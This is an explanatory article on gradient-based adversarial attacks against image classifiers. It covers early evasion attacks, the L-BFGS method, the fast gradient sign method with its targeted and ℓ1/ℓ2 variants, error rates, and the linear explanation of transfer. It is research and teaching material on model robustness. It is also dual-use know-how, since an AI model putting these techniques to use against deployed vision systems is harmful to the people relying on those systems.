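# Gradient-based adversarial examples in image classification: the fast gradient sign method, attacks that change few pixels, and their use against reinforcement learning

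## Image classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a trained network labels an airliner after a change that people can't see. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. The attacker computes the change, called the perturbation, from a model, most often using gradients, which are also used in training.

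Two early methods shaped much of the later work. The fast gradient sign method, from 2014, changes every pixel by a small amount, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, from 2015, changes a few pixels by a lot. From 2017, researchers also used both to attack reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions from what they observe, such as a video game screen.

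### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in a list of brightness values, one per pixel for a grey-scale image and three per pixel for a colour image. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. We call the resulting vector $x$, with $n$ entries.

Most experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so each image has 784 input values, or features. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The standard version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

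A neural network passes $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer puts out one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

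With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training goes through the labelled images and repeatedly adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers $J$.

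That direction comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives of $J$ with respect to every weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards, one layer at a time. A network with a single layer, $z = Wx + b$, is enough to see how. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - t_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Two further derivatives follow from it:

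$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_{ij}} = (p_i - t_i)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\,W_{ij}$$

Training uses the derivative on the left, which gives the effect of a weight on the loss. The one on the right gives the effect of pixel $j$ on the loss, and the derivatives for all pixels form the input gradient. In a deep network, backpropagation already computes the derivative with respect to each layer's input, because the calculation for the layer below depends on it. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, continue this chain to the image itself, which gives the input gradient $\partial J / \partial x$. Computing it takes about as much computation as the gradient for the weights, one forward and one backward pass.

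An attack is then training with the roles exchanged, as Mądry and colleagues set it out. Training holds the images fixed and minimises the loss over the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; J(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without this limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the pig image with a photograph of an airliner.

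### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, which measures the length of a vector. For example, one perturbation of the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) might change two pixels strongly and leave the other two alone, while another might shift every pixel by 0.1.

| Norm | What it measures | Perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | Perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |
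|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 |

So which perturbation is "smaller" depends on the norm. Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is a count, not a norm, and for colour images Serban and colleagues count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. A cap on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ normally gives a faint change all over the picture, whereas a cap on ℓ1 gives a scatter of strongly altered pixels, which Biggio and Roli (2017) compare to salt and pepper in *Wild Patterns*. None of these norms measures what a person sees. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance, though hardly anyone would notice.

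### Kinds of attack

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, such as "airliner" for an image of a pig, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The computation is similar, but a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Older security papers call these attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic" because "targeted" already meant an attack on a particular user or sample in that literature.

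Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, consider the black-box case more realistic but defend white-box tests as a measure of the worst case. Many cases fall between the two, and Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black box exists, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures its makers trained it on.

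An adversarial example made against one model often fools another, a property called transfer. An attacker without access to the target model's weights can therefore train a substitute, known as a surrogate, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and send them to the target.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies all of these as evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a model already in use. Poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data, are a separate subject.

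### Evasion attacks from 2004 to 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, got past spam filters by changing a few words in an email. Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word, so the most efficient attack changed the words with the largest weights first.

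Nonlinear classifiers at first seemed safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but supposed that the nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered. Biggio and Roli disagreed, arguing that the attack suited linear classifiers and so did not properly test a nonlinear one. A proper test requires knowing which features matter at a given point, and the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input provides this information.

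They published the resulting attack later in 2013 with six co-authors, Šrndić and Laskov among them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017 in the online version), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, start from a classifier that computes a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. From a malicious sample $x^0$ the attacker solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

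where $d$ is a distance such as ℓ1. The procedure takes a small step against the gradient of $g$. If the new point lies farther than $d_{\max}$ from the original, the procedure moves it back to the edge of the permitted region, and then it repeats until the score stops falling. It does not stop as soon as the score turns negative, because a defender could block a sample that only just gets through by shifting the threshold a little.

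In a demonstration on MNIST, the attack altered a "3" so that the classifier reliably took it for a "7", although the image looked only slightly like one. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard method that predates deep learning, trained on 100 digits. The attack took 500 steps, each changing the image by a total of ten grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The 5,000 levels of change would average about six per pixel if spread evenly. Although this classifier was linear, Biggio and Roli later described the digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. The paper's evidence on nonlinear models comes from its other experiment, on PDF files.

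There the features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal can corrupt a file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to fool a linear classifier, and a nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because their output was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and gradient descent made little progress. The attack worked far better on the networks when Biggio and colleagues added a term that favoured changes that made each file more like known legitimate ones.

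They also tried attackers who did not have the model and instead trained a surrogate on just 100 files labelled by the target. These attackers succeeded only slightly less often than those with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli count this as the first experiment to show transfer, though a limited one, since surrogate and target used the same learning algorithm.

### Szegedy and colleagues and the L-BFGS attack

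At the end of 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks learn, rather than security. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example", and ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, credits it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. The team looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

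For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, the problem is to

$$\min_\eta \; \lVert \eta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta) = l, \quad x + \eta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $f$ is the class the network assigns and $\eta$ is the perturbation. The last condition only keeps every pixel value valid. The condition on $f$ is the difficult one, because the assigned class jumps from one value to another and gives a search no hint of how near the jump is. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for class $l$, which varies smoothly. In the form that Carlini and Wagner give in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the new problem is

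$$\min_\eta \; c\,\lVert \eta \rVert_2^2 + J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\eta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ controls how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. If $c$ is too high, the perturbation stays tiny and may not change the network's classification. The attack succeeds when $c$ is too low, but it changes the image more than necessary. A search over values of $c$ therefore looks for the smallest successful perturbation. For each value, an optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS minimises the function while keeping each pixel between 0 and 1. It estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

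Biggio and colleagues had fixed the size of the change and moved the classifier's score as far as possible, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen outcome. Biggio and Roli argue that only the fixed-size version properly tests security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. They accept the smallest change as a measure of a model's sensitivity, which is closer to what Szegedy and colleagues wanted to study.

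The attack worked on AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recall in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the changed ImageNet pictures were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart. The same changed image often fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a different set of images. This transfer would be surprising if adversarial examples came from accidents in one network's weights.

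The obvious remedy was to add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues found some benefit from this, but L-BFGS was too slow for routine use because each value of $c$ required a new optimisation with many forward and backward passes. *DeepFool* (2015), a later attack that also looks for very small perturbations, was more than 30 times faster, according to Wiyatno and colleagues. Training adds to the computation because it needs examples for every image, and fresh ones as the weights change. If one example took 500 gradient computations, a number chosen only for illustration, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 30 million, compared with 60,000 in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues give this amount of computation as part of the reason why nobody had yet shown that such training could beat dropout, a standard technique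 against overfitting, on a leading benchmark.

The cause was also unknown. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in small pockets of the space of possible images, so improbable that random sampling around a real image would almost never find one. The most common guess was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them, perhaps together with overfitting from too little regularisation and too little averaging over several models. Security researchers had recently hoped that nonlinearity would instead protect classifiers. But Szegedy and colleagues had also found adversarial examples for softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, which was hard to explain by nonlinearity. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity was the cause.

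## 2014: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues posted their paper in December 2014 and presented it at ICLR the next year. Their argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not classify two images differently if all their pixels agree to within that precision. But even a linear classifier can classify such images differently when they have enough pixels, and the attack follows from how this happens.

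### The best small change to a linear score

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

A perturbation $\eta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \eta$. The attacker wants to raise the score as much as possible but may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, which is the ℓ∞ limit. Since every pixel has its own term in the sum, the attacker can deal with each one separately. The term $w_j \eta_j$ is largest when $\eta_j$ has the same sign as $w_j$ and uses the whole allowance, and it then equals $\varepsilon |w_j|$. The best perturbation and its effect are therefore

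$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w) \qquad\qquad w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where the sign function gives +1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.

If the average absolute weight is $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the shift equals $\varepsilon m n$. With $m$ fixed, the shift grows in proportion to $n$, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography"; steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something ordinary, such as a picture. A linear model responds only to the pattern that lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

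A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Take an average absolute weight of 0.01 and let each value move by eight of its 255 steps, so that $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$. One value then contributes only about 0.0003 to the score. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they shift it by

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

A two-class model can turn its score into a probability with the logistic function, the two-class version of softmax. A score of 0.5 gives the first class a probability of 62%. Lowering the score by 0.96, to −0.46, reduces that probability to 39%, so the model picks the second class instead.

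Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If the attacker tosses a coin for the sign of each change, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, and they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. When all the weights have the same absolute value of 0.01, this comes to

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

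A shift of that size changes the 62% by less than half a percentage point. The computed perturbation is about 55 times as effective as random noise, a factor equal to the square root of 3,072. The advantage is smaller when the weights differ in size, about 44 times if they follow a normal distribution. It also grows with the size of the image. With weights of equal size, it would be 388 times for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. Random noise is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it often even lowers the loss.

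### From a linear score to a network's loss

The loss of a deep network isn't a linear function of the image. Close to a given image, though, a linear function approximates it, in the same way that a tangent approximates a curve:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the input gradient. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the attacker only has to maximise the second. That is the problem just solved, with the input gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution:

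$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find the derivative of that loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker then brightens pixels with a positive derivative by $\varepsilon$ and darkens pixels with a negative one by $\varepsilon$, regardless of the derivative's size.

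According to the approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the loss FGSM reaches falls short of the true maximum within the limit by at most an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. Halving a small $\varepsilon$ therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter but only halves the gain. The lemma does not specify how small $\varepsilon$ has to be for a particular network, and if the loss curves sharply, one step could be useless at any $\varepsilon$ large enough to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to be linear enough for one step to work, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

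### Targets, pixel limits and cost

FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it is untargeted. The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

This matters most on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar and an untargeted attack may only make a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried aiming the single step at a random class and at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

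An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can still use the untargeted version by treating the model's prediction as correct. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) do this with game-playing agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, since a game frame has no correct label. They assume the trained agent's preferred action is right and raise the loss for that action.

The step can also push a pixel outside the valid range. A white pixel can't become brighter, so implementations usually clip the result:

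$$x'_j = \min\big(1, \, \max(0, \, x_j + \eta_j)\big)$$

For a linear score, the clipped step is still the best one possible, because each pixel moves as far in the useful direction as $\varepsilon$ and the valid pixel range allow. Clipping does make the step less effective. For example, most of an MNIST image is black background, which cannot be made darker. The 2014 formula has no clipping, and clipping is optional in CleverHans, a library of standard attacks described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018). Two tests that report the same $\varepsilon$ may therefore allow slightly different changes.

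The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, or "one call to back-propagation" in the words of *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Taking the signs and adding them to the image requires almost no further computation. Making one adversarial example for each MNIST training image therefore takes 60,000 gradient computations, compared with 30 million in the earlier illustration for L-BFGS. Training on fresh adversarial examples made this way takes about twice as long as ordinary training, according to *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015). Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast attack largely so that they could train on adversarial examples.

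### The same problem under other limits

The sign in FGSM comes from the ℓ∞ limit, and other limits lead to other attacks. Write $g$ for the input gradient. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solve the linear problem for any limit of the form $\lVert \eta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$ with $p$ greater than 1:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g) \left( \frac{|g|}{\lVert g \rVert_q} \right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}} \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

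The formula applies to each pixel separately, and the exponent controls how much the size of the pixel's derivative matters. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent falls to zero, so every nonzero derivative counts equally and only its sign matters. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, and the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to the permitted length. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound. The fraction is below 1 for every pixel except the one with the largest derivative, so the changes to the other pixels shrink to zero and this pixel receives the entire budget. If several pixels tie for the largest derivative, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

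In an image, changing one pixel usually can't use up the whole ℓ1 budget, because the pixel reaches black or white first. Huang and colleagues therefore rank the pixels by the size of their derivatives, change the first one as far as it will go, and continue down the list until the budget runs out. They also set the limits of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks to match FGSM. If FGSM moves each of $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$, its perturbation has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ and a total change of $\varepsilon n$, so these are the limits for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

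A four-pixel image with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) shows the difference. Let the input gradient be (−0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1.

| Limit | Best change | In the example | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: at most 0.1 per pixel | the sign of the gradient, times 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.11 |
| ℓ2: length at most 0.2 | the gradient, rescaled to length 0.2 | (−0.17, 0.09, 0.06, 0) | 0.14 |
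| ℓ1: total change at most 0.4 | the largest derivatives first, each pixel as far as it can go | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.18 |

Under the ℓ1 limit, the first pixel falls from 0.2 to 0 and can go no lower, so the second pixel changes by the remaining 0.2. The predicted rise is greatest in this row partly because of how the limits are scaled. Any change within the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the other two, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks can never do worse than the ℓ∞ attack on the linear problem. This doesn't show that they are better attacks in general, and a person is more likely to notice two strongly altered pixels than a faint change everywhere.

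The ℓ1 solution uses the gradient to select which pixels to change and leaves the rest of the image alone. Shaham and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network, the standard type for images, that classified 99.09% of MNIST's test digits correctly. In several of their examples, changing a single pixel made the network misclassify the digit. They don't report how often this worked, so the examples show only that such images exist.

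An ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of pixels changed, alters the choice again. Suppose the attacker in the example may change only one pixel, but by any amount. The first pixel has the largest derivative but can fall by only 0.2, for a predicted rise of 0.12. The second has half that derivative but can increase by 0.5, for a predicted rise of 0.15. An attacker under an ℓ0 limit should therefore consider both a pixel's derivative and how far it can still move. The linear approximation is also less reliable for such large changes, because it holds only near the original image.

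### Results on trained classifiers

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the picture looked identical, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints these figures from the 2014 paper.

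Goodfellow and colleagues say that 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. This fits a scale from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255, or about 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be almost two levels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store so small a perturbation. This makes the panda a literal example of the opening argument about precision. It also means an attacker would have to feed the numbers straight into the network, or round them to whole grey levels and check that the attack still worked.

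One picture proves little about how often an attack succeeds. For that, the paper gives error rates on whole test sets.

| Data | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s | logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST | softmax regression, no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
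| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit computes several linear functions of its input and outputs the largest value. Such a network misclassified fewer than 1% of unchanged MNIST digits. The attack raised its error rate to about 90%, roughly what random guessing gives with ten classes, but the network gave its wrong answers very high confidence. The softmax model did far worse than guessing. For the deep networks, the high confidence is perhaps more worrying than the error rate, since a user can't catch the errors by rejecting uncertain answers.

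For the CIFAR-10 figure, Goodfellow and colleagues first transformed the images so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, then applied the limit of 0.1 to the transformed values. The limit is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not 10% of the brightness range, and the result can't be compared directly with later CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

Logistic regression is the one case in the table where FGSM involves no approximation. The model separates 3s from 7s with a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$. With the correct label $y$ written as +1 or −1, its loss is

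$$J = \log\big(1 + e^{-y s}\big)$$

This loss depends on the image only through $ys$, which is positive when the model is right, and it rises whenever $ys$ falls. To maximise the loss, the attacker therefore only has to lower $ys$ as far as possible, which is the linear problem again. The perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the largest loss within the limit is

$$J_{\max} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y s}\big)$$

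So the model fails on every image whose margin $ys$ is smaller than $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. In the experiment, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, because almost no digit had a large enough margin. No attack under the same ℓ∞ limit can do better against this model. Every 3 receives the same perturbation, and every 7 receives its negative. People can't recognise the difference between a 3 and a 7 in this pattern.

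With ten classes, the method is no longer exact, even without hidden layers. The input gradient of a softmax model combines the weights for all the classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, which change as the image changes. One step was still enough to make the model misclassify 99.9% of the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues report that another attack needing little computation also reliably produces adversarial examples. It rotates the image's vector of pixel values by a small angle towards the gradient, which doesn't turn the picture itself. They took the success of such simple methods as evidence for their linear explanation. The paper also tests ensembles, training on FGSM examples, and whether adversarial examples transfer between models.

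### Is 0.25 a small change?

On MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ means that every pixel can change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 of 255 grey levels. The panda's pixels changed by about one level. The MNIST perturbation is clearly visible, and the argument from the precision of image files doesn't apply to it.

In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues defend the number on different grounds. MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. People read the altered digits without difficulty.

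If every pixel in an image of a digit were either 0 (black) or 1 (white), a perturbation of 0.25 would leave the white pixels at 0.75 or above and the black ones at 0.25 or below. Rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme would restore the original exactly, so a classifier that fails on such an image has missed information that is easy to recover. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, rounding would no longer work, because an attacker could erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey.

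The defence works for black-and-white drawings but not for photographs, where intermediate values matter. In their ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues kept to $\varepsilon \le 16/255$, a quarter of the MNIST value, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they see them at all. They had tried larger steps first. At 128/255, FGSM brought the accuracy of Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, close to zero, but people couldn't recognise the pictures either, so we can learn little about adversarial examples from that error rate.

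So a perturbation of 0.25 is small enough for the definition used here, because a person can still read the digit correctly, but it is visible, unlike the one in the panda example. The MNIST error rates show that classifiers fail on digits that people find easy, not that an attacker in 2014 could make a classifier misread nine digits out of ten without anyone noticing.

### Speed instead of the smallest change

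FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative by the full $\varepsilon$, even if half as much would fool the network and even if the pixel hardly affects the loss. An ℓ∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ allows these extra changes, but they make the perturbation larger by other measures, such as ℓ2 length. On MNIST, an unclipped FGSM perturbation of 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of up to $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to keep this length short, and it averaged only 1.36 on their MNIST network when it targeted the easiest wrong class.

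*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* states that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal, and measures the difference under the ℓ∞ limit too, using a search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM succeeded on each image. When the target was the easiest wrong class on MNIST, FGSM needed 0.22 on average, compared with 0.13 for the paper's own slow attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.015 and 0.0092.

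The gap was much wider when they picked the target class at random. FGSM then reached the target for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images at any value of $\varepsilon$, while their attack always succeeded. On ImageNet, FGSM's success rate was 2%. Yet in the untargeted ImageNet test, both attacks succeeded every time with an average change of 0.004, about one grey level. A single step seems to be much better at moving an image out of its correct class than into a particular other one. FGSM fixes the direction of the step at the original image, so raising $\varepsilon$ only moves the image further along the same line.

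A fixed $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee success in an untargeted attack either. Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for values between 2/255 and 32/255, compared with about 22% on unchanged images. Carlini and Wagner reached 100% success on correctly classified images, with a separate search for each one. The error rate in Kurakin's tests barely changed over a sixteenfold range of $\varepsilon$, which suggests that the search helps because a short step probably works on some images where a longer one overshoots.

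Mądry and colleagues later advised strongly against relying on FGSM for attack or defence, because the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the loss nearby. A high error rate under FGSM proves that a model is vulnerable at that $\varepsilon$, since the attack has found images the model misclassifies, but a low error rate may only mean that a single step was too weak to find such images.

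## Why one gradient step works and why it fools other models

FGSM's single step should work only if a network's output doesn't change erratically between nearby images. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is that tiny changes add up in a deep network as they do in a linear score, because the network's parts are nearly linear. Rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and maxout units are made of linear pieces. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, but people tune networks that use them to stay mostly in the steeper, almost linear range, where training is easier.

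The explanation also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, not the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suspected. In a nearly linear network, any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the input gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one causes an error.

Transfer follows from the same reasoning if different models have similar gradients. Let $g$ be the input gradient of the attacker's model and $g'$ that of another model. An FGSM step computed on the attacker's model changes the other model's loss by about

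$$\varepsilon \sum_j \mathrm{sign}(g_j)\, g'_j$$

The two gradients don't have to match closely. Suppose all the derivatives in $g'$ have the same size and the signs agree for only 60% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The 40% that disagree cancel most of the effect, leaving a fifth of the effect of a step computed on the other model itself. That is still about 11 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

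### Tests of the linear explanation

To test how far the linear approximation holds, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, varying $\varepsilon$ from negative to positive values. The maxout network's ten logits followed straight lines with a few bends. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow range around the original image, and its wrong answers stayed the same over long stretches. This test covered only one image and one network. The ImageNet error rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured fit the approximation less well, because they barely changed between step sizes of 2/255 and 32/255, whereas a network that was linear over that whole range should fail more often as the step grows.

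If linearity causes this vulnerability, a strongly nonlinear model should behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a class a high probability only for images close to a stored template. Under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, such a network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unchanged digits. For images of random noise, it never gave any class a probability above 50%, while a maxout network did so for 98.35% of them. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training images.

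Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. If so, averaging over several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble. It misclassified 87.9% when the attack used only one member's gradient. This second result is also strong evidence of transfer, since the other eleven networks played no part in making those images.

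The other idea was that a network would resist the attack if it learned what digits look like, not just how to tell them apart. They tested this on a generative model, the MP-DBM, which misclassified 0.88% of unchanged digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. They acknowledged that another generative model might do better.

An explanation of transfer must also account for why different models often choose the same wrong class. Researchers made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave those that fooled it to two shallow models.

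| Model | Same class as the maxout network, all its errors | Same class, only where both models err |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Random guessing among the nine wrong classes would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which explains much, but not all, of the agreement. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, which they took as a sign that even this model behaves partly linearly. But the agreement could also mean that all three models had learned the same patterns from the data, regardless of the models' form.

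### Does the damage grow with the size of the image?

The argument is weaker about the effect of image size. The shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays the same. Even then, the score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the shift does not grow relative to the score, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

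In one experiment, a linear support vector machine was trained on MNIST's 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. So having 51 times as many pixels didn't make the classifier easier to fool.

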